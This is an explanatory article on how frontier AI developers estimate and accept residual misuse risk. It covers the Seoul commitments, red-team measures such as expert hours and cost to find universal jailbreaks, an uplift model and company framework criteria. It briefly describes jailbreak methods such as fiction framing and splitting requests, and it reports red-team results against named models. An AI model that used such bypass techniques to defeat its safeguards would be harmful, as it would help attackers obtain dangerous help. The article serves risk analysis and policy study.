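# Residual risk acceptance in frontier AI safeguard determinations

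## What it means to accept the risk that remains

Risk acceptance is an AI developer's decision to proceed with a model while knowing that a stated risk of serious harm remains. Proceeding can mean training the model further, letting the developer's own staff use it, or releasing it to customers. The decision arises mainly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, because some of their abilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Developers put safeguards around these models, but the safeguards sometimes fail, so someone at the company has to judge whether the harm that could still occur is small enough to accept.

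Most of the vocabulary comes from general risk management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists the terms in ISO 31073, which replaced ISO Guide 73 in 2022; the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) is an identical text. ISO wrote the terms for "risks faced by organizations", so they need care when applied to AI. An epidemic started with a chatbot's help would mostly harm people outside the company that developed the chatbot. A developer that accepts such a risk accepts it for those people, and ISO's definition of acceptance does not require their consent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the substance of its analysis from a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people.

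### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen. A novice here has basic technical training but no specialist skill, and a known pathogen is one that biologists have already described. Excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies, show that several companies test for roughly this ability. The developer wants to release the model to the public with refusals, classifiers and account monitoring as protections.

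The inherent risk is the risk the model would pose with no safeguards in place, when anyone could ask for help and get the best answer it can give. Nobody plans to release the model in that state, but the inherent risk determines whether it needs special protection at all. Developers usually assess this risk indirectly, by testing what the model can do and comparing the result with a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous capability at which the company's safety framework, its published policy on such dangers, requires safeguards. Google DeepMind makes the link to inherent risk explicit by defining its thresholds as levels that may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures".

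A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the scale of harm. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Account monitoring works more slowly. Staff or software look across a customer's whole history for a pattern that wouldn't be visible in any single message, and the company can then close the account.

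Refusals, classifiers and monitoring can each fail in a different way. The model may not refuse a request in an unfamiliar form. A classifier meant to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology will misclassify some messages. Monitoring may detect a customer's misuse only after the customer has the answer. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run them on another machine without the classifiers or monitoring, so security of the weights is also a safeguard.

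ISO defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment". Here it includes the risk that a novice gets past all three protections. It also includes routes to harm that the developer never thought of, since ISO adds in a note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". Any estimate of residual risk leaves out those routes.

A safeguard determination is the developer's recorded finding that the safeguards are, or are not, enough for a given use or release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the steps that lead up to it in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company identifies its key risks, sets thresholds, tests whether the model has reached one, and adds safeguards if it has. The company then determines whether those safeguards are enough. Its finding applies only to the use or release it names. Refusals,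 classifiers and monitoring might be enough for a model that customers reach through the developer's own servers, but nearly worthless for one whose weights anyone can download, because whoever downloads the model can run it without the classifiers.

### Jailbreaks

In a July 2026 proposal for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic described them as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. For example, a user might present a request as fiction or split it into pieces that each look harmless. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer most or all of a class of harmful requests it should refuse.

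Whether a jailbreak is universal matters a great deal in the pathogen example, because making a pathogen takes many steps and a novice will get stuck on many of them. If every question needed a new jailbreak, the novice would have to be both patient and skilled at jailbreaking. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, possibly by someone else, and then works for the whole project.

The AI Security Institute reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, although for some models and some kinds of request this took far more expert time than before. The institute is a British government body with early access to many models' safeguards and no product to sell, so this is fairly strong evidence that the weakness is general. It is weaker evidence about harm because,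 as the institute cautions, a model's compliance does not show whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Developers do not claim that their safeguards resist every jailbreak, and they can't. People can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, and testers can try only a few of them. When a test team finds no jailbreak, the developer learns only that this team failed in the time it had. Tightening the safeguards can also block legitimate users. A classifier that blocked every message about biology would stop medical students as well as the novice. According to the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. CNAS also regards all models as vulnerable in principle.

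The industry has started to grade jailbreaks by severity. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system similar to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily an attacker can deploy it. Such a scale is useful mainly to a company that expects to keep some models in service despite known jailbreaks.

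### Acceptance and what people mistake for it

ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". People easily mistake several other things for that decision.

Accepting a risk is different from estimating it. In ISO's scheme, risk analysis estimates the size of a risk, and risk evaluation compares that estimate with risk criteria to determine whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. Neither step commits anyone to a course of action. A team could carefully estimate that the pathogen model adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of a serious outbreak (an invented figure), but the estimate alone would not settle whether the company should release the model. The company could still decline to release it after a favourable evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues likewise treat deployment as a separate decision, which a company takes up after it has deemed the risk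 acceptable.

A finding that the model has not reached a capability threshold describes what the model can do, but in practice it often takes the place of a decision to accept risk. If the pathogen model falls just short of the threshold in its tests, the framework requires no special safeguards, the release goes ahead, and nobody has to estimate the remaining risk. Some risk still remains, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or a later tool may extend it. In effect, the company accepted that risk for every model below the threshold when it set the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier developers rely on capability thresholds to determine acceptance, and that they often leave out the safety margin meant to cover this sort of error, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

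Toleration is a troublesome term because it has two meanings. ISO defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the residual risk" in pursuit of its objectives, an attitude that exists before any particular decision. In the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") tradition, a tolerable risk is one that people put up with on condition that they keep reducing it as far as is practicable. The developer might open the pathogen model to a few hundred vetted laboratories while its engineers build a better classifier. Someone still has to accept the larger risk in the months before the classifier is ready, and ISO's note on acceptance allows them to do so while treatment is under way. The typical failure is that the better classifier never arrives and the interim arrangement becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

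ISO's list has no entry for a waiver, which excuses someone from following a rule. For example, a manager might exempt one pharmaceutical customer from the developer's policy of running classifiers on all traffic. This may create a new risk, which then needs its own acceptance. But waiving a rule doesn't always change the risk, as when the rule only concerns paperwork. Even a company that complies with all its rules can face a residual risk that someone must accept or refuse.

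### Five questions for any acceptance decision

ISO's definitions, read together, imply most of what a complete acceptance decision has to settle. It comes to five questions.

1. Which risk? Acceptance applies to a particular risk, so the decision has to name one. "Biological misuse" is too broad. "A novice uses the public service to get working help with a known pathogen" is narrow enough to examine, and it makes plain that theft of the weights needs separate treatment.

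2. How large is it? ISO expresses the level of a risk as a combination of consequences and their likelihood, in numbers or in words. A test score on its own doesn't supply this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives a 6.2 per cent chance of breaking the biological safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon within one attempt, and that figure leaves open how many people would try and what they could do with the answer.

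3. Against what criterion? An acceptance criterion is the standard that separates acceptable residual risk from unacceptable. ISO expects an organisation to have such terms of reference when it evaluates a risk. A developer that first sees the estimate and then picks the standard can justify almost any release.

4. By whose authority? ISO's "risk owner" is the person or entity with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. An acceptance authority is narrower: the person or body entitled to accept a residual risk on the organisation's behalf. A team that only advises does not qualify, however expert it is.

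5. Under what conditions does the acceptance lapse? Accepted risks, in ISO's terms, remain subject to monitoring and review. The question here goes a step further than ISO does, because a review with no trigger and no consequence can go on for ever. For the pathogen model, the acceptance might end on a fixed date, or when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, or when the developer connects the model to laboratory equipment.

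A developer may accept a biological risk, a cyber risk and a risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions, each on its own terms, without asking whether the total is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly assess risks one at a time and leave the criteria for accepting the total absent or implicit. They do not offer a solution, and it isn't obvious how to add the chance of an epidemic to the chance of a crippled power grid.

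### The promise made at Seoul

Individual companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. The first joint promise to hold residual risk to a stated limit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

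The central promise of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; plain-text copy in the AGORA database) is that each company will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it will keep risks within them. Companies will develop and deploy a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.

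The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also carry out the assessments. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents may acceptably occur. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' commitments are voluntary. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them on the day but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

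The commitments also have a logical gap. They let a company define a threshold by estimated risk, by model capability, or by other factors such as deployment context. If the threshold is a level of estimated risk, the promise is straightforward, because residual risk is either below it or above it. Most developers chose capability, and the wording does not work for that kind of threshold. Classifiers and account monitoring make the pathogen model's help harder to get, but the model is still just as able to help a novice. It stays above its capability threshold however good the safeguards become, so "below the threshold" cannot be the test for releasing it. The company needs a second standard, for the risk that remains, and the Seoul text does not include one.

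The commitments partly answer the other questions. Companies must assess severe risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and take the effect of safeguards into account, which covers the first question and part of the second. They must assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but the text does not specify who may accept a risk or how senior that person should be. They must also keep monitoring whether their safeguards are adequate, but nothing in the text makes an earlier decision to proceed expire if the safeguards turn out weaker than the company believed.

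## How the remaining misuse risk is estimated

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess their residual risk, but the commitments do not specify a method. For misuse, developers usually begin with red teaming, in which their own staff or paid outsiders attack the safeguards. These tests produce refusal rates, hours of effort and counts of harmful tasks completed. Estimating risk from these results requires assumptions about who would try to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying, and what they could do with its answers.

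### What the usual tests measure

Refusal rates are the easiest of these figures to produce. Testers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests, many of them wrapped in known jailbreaks, and count how many it declines. Because the list stays the same, the rate is useful for detecting whether a safeguard has got worse between two versions of a model. It is a poor guide to risk because attackers can choose their attacks and keep trying. If every try had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the model would refuse 99 per cent of attacks, but someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The refusal rate also doesn't account for bans, which might stop that person long before the 300th try.

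*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) calculates what an attacker using the research nonprofit's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives the cost as about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could say only that the cost for these models was above $14,200. Expert guidance made the search much more effective. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided attacks yielded 385.

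The $14,200 figure is a lower bound for FAR.AI's own toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that it does not certify either model as secure. Other attackers have done better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

Testers can also measure how much harmful work an attacker still gets done. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. If a jailbreak made a model comply but worsened its answers, those answers would get lower scores. Testers can't assume that jailbreaks will have this effect, however. The UK AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate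 as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The share of tasks completed counts every task equally, so it overstates the danger if a jailbreak works on three quarters of the requests but fails on the one step a novice can't learn elsewhere. It also overstates the danger if the attacker could have got the same help from other tools. Anthropic illustrates this in its draft severity scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

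Attackers can use a jailbreak only until the developer detects and patches it. But response time is normally measured from detection, so the average leaves out jailbreaks that nobody notices. Tests can also misjudge how quickly attackers would use a jailbreak. A tester with a working jailbreak can submit every request in an afternoon, before any patch arrives, while a novice in a laboratory might need only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer patch after every three completed requests during the test, or every 24 hours if that comes sooner, to match what a real novice would face. Patching doesn't work for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't patch the copies other people run.

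### Expert hours in the UK institute's tests

The UK institute publishes how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models from different points in 2024 and 2025. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute team member Davies (2025), adds comparisons between kinds of request and between companies. Neither source names the models. The institute did name OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in an evaluation that Willison (2026) linked to on his blog on 30 April 2026, and The Decoder reported the result.

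| Reported | Model | Kind of misuse | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed | Biological | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| December 2025 | Unnamed, released six months after the one above | Biological | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| December 2025 | One unnamed model, tested on two kinds of request | Biological; other | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes | Davies |
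| December 2025 | Recent models from different companies | Biological | About 30 minutes to 5 hours | Davies |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |

The rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours is real progress. An expert could break the earlier model with a public attack but needed a new one for the later model. Davies credits the companies' investment in defences more than any growth in the models' intelligence. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard capability test explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better, and has to test its next model too.

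The figures are less useful for tracking progress over longer periods. The fortyfold gain comes from comparing two models. GPT-5.5's six hours can't be compared with the earlier model's seven, because one test concerned cyberattacks and the other biology. Davies also says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If a model released next year also takes seven hours to break, its safeguards may well be stronger than today's. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human labour will not measure the resources needed for an attack that a computer mostly carries out.

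Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, so a risk estimate based on expert hours understates the barrier for a novice working alone. But it overstates the barrier for a novice who finds the finished jailbreak on a forum and may need almost no time.

A figure can also go out of date before release. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates, and the institute has no equivalent figure for the released version.

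### From effort to risk in Clymer's model

Clymer and colleagues, several of them at the UK institute, wanted to connect such tests to a decision, so they wrote a safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Theirs centres on a calculation of uplift, the expected harm that an AI assistant adds to what would happen without it. The calculation covers one route to harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

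The developer starts with a world that doesn't have the assistant. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, $a$, and the average damage from a successful one, $D$. They also estimate how long people persist before they give up, expressed as a probability density $f_T(t)$, and the chance $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ that someone who has worked for a time $t$ succeeds. The expected annual damage is then

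$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

In words, the integral averages the chance of success over people who persist for different lengths of time. (The equation as printed in the paper uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant here, which appears to be a slip.)

Next the experts draw a second success curve, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, for novices who have the assistant with no safeguards. They base it partly on tests of what the assistant can do. If the assistant is dangerous, this curve rises faster than the first, because a novice makes more progress in a month of work.

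The safeguard tests measure how many harmful requests each red-team member gets answered in a given time. The developer combines these results and extrapolates from them to estimate $E(r)$, the time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. A red team that keeps losing its accounts has little time left to look for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds a time penalty for each ban that would have happened. A separate team sets the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use.

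The safeguards then delay the novice's progress:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the number of requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected assistant. Suppose a novice makes ten requests a day and needs 300 answers, which takes 30 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 20 days in total, the novice has the chance of success on day 50 that they would otherwise have had on day 30. Someone who gives up on day 40 never reaches that point. The safeguards in this calculation can all be broken, but they still reduce risk because breaking them takes time that some people won't spend. The developer puts the delayed curve into the same integral to get $R_{\text{post}}$, and the uplift is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$.

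Estimating the remaining risk doesn't always require a calculation. If evading the safeguards clearly takes longer than the assistant's help would save, experts can see that a novice would do better without the assistant.

The safeguards may weaken after release, when far more people start trying to get around them. The imagined developer continues red-teaming and allows itself one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access when the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit. Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to test whether a month is fast enough. Novices begin attempts at random times, a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day, and from then on everyone progresses as if the safeguards were gone. Risk doesn't jump immediately, because attempts take time. With their example inputs, it crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so the developer has enough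 time to respond. They chose the one-month figure arbitrarily. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days, and they leave that case unsolved.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the assumptions are false, though they think a developer can set each one cautiously. For instance, they assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A real assistant could also encourage people who would never have tried, or steer a novice towards a deadlier pathogen. The calculation would leave out both effects unless the experts raised $a$ or $D$ to allow for them. It also excludes experienced attackers and people who steal the weights, so the developer has to argue separately in the safety case that novices using this one route are the only serious concern.

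### A worked estimate

A much cruder version of the calculation, with invented figures, makes the role of each input easier to see. In the earlier example of the model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, suppose that 200 people a year make a serious attempt. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without the model and a 0.5 per cent chance with its unrestricted help. The safeguards either stop a person completely or fail completely, and 10 per cent of the people obtain a working bypass.

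Without the model, the expected number of successes is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year. If everyone had unrestricted help from the model, it would be 200 × 0.005 = 1, so the unprotected model adds 0.8. With the safeguards, 20 people have the higher chance of success and 180 have the lower one, which gives 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28. The model now adds 0.08 successes a year, or about one every twelve and a half years.

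If somebody posts the bypass online and 80 per cent of the attackers get it, the expected total rises to 0.84, of which the model adds 0.64. Most of the protection is gone, although the safeguards haven't changed and a red team would still take just as long to find its own bypass.

That leak matters more the longer the developer takes to respond. If the bypass circulates for one month before the developer closes it, and attempts are spread evenly over the year, the model adds about 0.13 successes that year. If it circulates for six months, the model adds 0.36. This calculation treats each attempt as if it took place within a single month, a simplification that Clymer's simulation avoids.

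| Input | Invented value | Where a real value would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | Expert guess |
| Success without the model | 0.1% | Expert guess |
| Success with unrestricted help | 0.5% | Expert guess, informed by tests of the model |
| Attackers with a bypass | 10% | Red-team results, plus a guess about how long novices persist |
| Attackers with a bypass after a leak | 80% | Guess |
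| Time until the leak is closed | 1 month | The developer's record with earlier jailbreaks, if the next one is similar |

Even the partly measured inputs require extrapolation. The UK institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

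Writing a feasible protocol is one early step, and a novice who has done it can still fail at any later stage, so that result does not establish the fivefold increase in the example.

The example also assumes that the people who obtain a bypass are no more capable than the rest. Patient and resourceful people are probably more likely both to get past the safeguards and to succeed in the laboratory. If the 20 people with a bypass had twice the usual chances of success (0.2 per cent without the model and 1 per cent with it), the model would add 0.16 successes a year, double the original estimate. Clymer's version partly accounts for this, because it assumes that the people who persist longest get furthest with both tasks.

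### The objection of false precision

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 0.08 is mostly guesswork. It assumes 200 attempts. If there were 2,000, which no red-team result could rule out, the model with its safeguards would add 0.8 successes a year, as many as the unprotected model adds at 200 attempts. With 20 attempts, the safeguarded model would add 0.008. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Their safety case needs evidence that experts chose those parameters cautiously, and the evidence it lists for this is expert assessment.

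Using cautious values for every input doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a developer overstates the number of attempts, the effect of the model's help and the share of attackers with a bypass by a factor of three each, the estimate is 27 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that estimates like this would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for frontier AI from the standpoint of safety engineering. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They object to safety cases that begin only when a system is ready to deploy, not to numbers as such. But a calculation with several unmeasured inputs is easy to abuse in this way. A team that wants to release a model can halve the estimated risk by assuming 100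 attempts a year instead of 200, and nobody could prove the lower figure wrong.

The usual reply is that a verbal judgment relies on the same guesses without stating them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes safety cases that justify a deployment by showing that misuse risk is "tolerably low". Anyone who concludes this about the pathogen model must have beliefs about how many people would try to misuse it, how much it would help them and how many would get past the safeguards. If those beliefs are written down as numbers, a colleague who disagrees can point to the one they dispute and check whether changing it would change the outcome. Clymer and colleagues similarly argue that an uncertain risk model is generally more helpful than none.

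The reply is a persuasive defence of doing the calculation, but it does not make the result reliable enough to compare with a fixed limit. The comparisons within the example are more reliable than its totals. Under its assumptions, the safeguards remove 90 per cent of the added risk whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000, and a widely shared bypass makes that risk eight times larger in either case. A developer can therefore learn from such an estimate that preventing leaks deserves more effort than another round of refusal training, even without knowing the number of attackers. To claim that the remaining risk is below some number of successes a year, the developer also needs to estimate the number of attackers, and it should give a range wide enough to include the values its own experts would defend.

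## How company frameworks word the acceptable level

An estimate of residual risk can settle a decision only if the developer has a standard to compare it with. Most company safety frameworks express this standard in words such as "acceptable", "sufficient" and "appropriate", and very few give a figure.

OpenAI works under both its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is its own policy on severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second document on 28 May, it described the first as still the foundation of its approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has reached version 3.3, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). For xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, the table uses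 the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Developer | Standard | Measured against | Number | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Severe harm from the proposed deployment | Defines severe harm (thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost); no limit on likelihood | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 |
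| OpenAI | Residual risk "within acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins" | Scale and probability of harm, reviewed by capability tier | Defines the harms covered (over 50 deaths or $1 billion lost in one incident); no limit on likelihood | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Google | Residual risk brought "to an acceptable level" | Increase in the likelihood of harm from the deployment | None in the acceptance rules | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
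| Anthropic | Safeguards meet the level that a capability threshold triggers | Named deployment and security standards | No limit on likelihood | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Risk Reports assess overall risk | Risk across all deployed models | Defines one capability threshold (two years of AI progress in one) | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
| xAI | Model answers few restricted requests | Test results | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | August 2025 |
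| Meta | Mitigations reduce risk to a moderate level | Help towards listed threat scenarios | None | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Low or medium risk may proceed with safeguards; higher risk needs further review | Capability and the effect of safeguards | None | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Appropriate safeguards in place before deployment | Critical capability thresholds | None | February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Scrutiny increases with a model's risk score | Capability, intended use and autonomy | A score, not a likelihood of harm | 2025 |

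The figures in OpenAI's two documents set how severe an outcome must be for each policy to cover it. An attack that killed 100 people and did little economic damage would count under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. A reviewer could not use either definition to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such an attack is acceptable.

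### Required safeguards

Until February 2026, Anthropic based its decisions mainly on required levels of protection. When a model reached certain capability thresholds, the company had to raise its safeguards to the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment Standard, the ASL-3 Security Standard or both. In October 2024, Anthropic described four planned layers for ASL-3 deployment: access controls, classifiers that scan messages in real time, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks.

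This kind of standard is relatively easy to audit. For the model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, a reviewer could check that all four layers existed without estimating how many people would attempt an attack. But the reviewer would still not know whether the layers worked well enough. Version 2 therefore also required Anthropic to show that its protections were robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and someone has to judge how robust the protections must be and how persistent the attempts they must withstand.

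A company can also change what its standard requires. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard in a revision it called minor. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standards for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The narrower standard may well have been more realistic, but a claim to have met ASL-3 security now covered fewer threats.

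Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, introduced Risk Reports that Anthropic says "quantify risk across all our deployed models", along with published roadmaps of safety goals. The reports are an improvement because readers can ask how much danger remains, as well as whether the prescribed safeguards are in place. But a company can quantify a risk without deciding how much risk is too much. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it, but this doesn't commit the company to anything.

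Google recommends a level of security for model weights at each of its main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The security levels follow a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. Google recommends level 2+ for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. It can accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate on other grounds, such as parity with the protection of similar models.

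The firmest rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to its highest capability thresholds, called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In effect, it accepts no residual risk from continued development before then.

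In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable, but it was still using version 2 when the first one did. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the threshold, and wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the document, most of which dates back to 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation under the existing framework.

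OpenAI's more recent publications describe more of its practice but don't set a measurable limit. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, offered initial guidelines, which OpenAI was still working to codify in a framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes protections from training through to release, which together must be sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access people have to it.

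### Numerical test results

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 contains a rare numerical criterion for acceptance. To deploy a system, the company required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in its tests. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI used MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure, and required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2.

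A model can clearly fail these limits, which is an advantage over the vaguer standards. xAI chose the figures before it tested the next model, so it couldn't quietly adjust the standard to fit the result. Anyone with access to the same test could repeat the measurement.

Like refusal rates, though, they are weak limits on risk because attackers can choose their methods and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer. The MASK limit is even looser, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of test cases would pass.

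xAI would need an argument connecting the answer rate to expected harm, because test results alone don't show why 5 per cent is the right threshold. That argument would depend on the same guesses about attackers that make estimates of residual risk so uncertain.

OpenAI also plans for numerical limits, but on individual safeguards. For each safeguard it selects, the company is supposed to choose a measure of effectiveness and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must reach. For the pathogen model, the threshold might be a minimum share of dangerous requests that a classifier has to block. OpenAI sets these thresholds for each deployment, so the framework contains no general figure. Someone still has to judge the safeguards together, because classifiers and monitors could each pass their own tests while sharing a blind spot, such as requests in a rare language.

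### Sufficiency and proportionality

OpenAI expresses that overall judgment with the phrase "sufficiently minimize". Minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" implies that some larger amount is acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who advise on these decisions, considers how capable the model is, what severe harm it could cause, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. The group can find that it is confident in the safeguards, ask for more evidence, or recommend different safeguards or conditions.

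In the previous section's invented pathogen example, the model added 0.8 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.08 with them. Two reviewers who agreed on every fact and on the text of the framework could still reach opposite conclusions. One could call the risk sufficiently minimised because the safeguards had removed 90 per cent of it. The other could say it was not, because one extra successful attack every twelve and a half years might kill thousands of people.

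AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, makes a related objection. It finds the framework clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together, but says the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, such as 90 or 99 per cent confidence that the safeguards will work. The review concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a little harsh, since the framework does require an assessment of residual risk and a finding of confidence. But because the framework doesn't state how much confidence is needed, an outsider can hardly ever show that OpenAI broke the rule.

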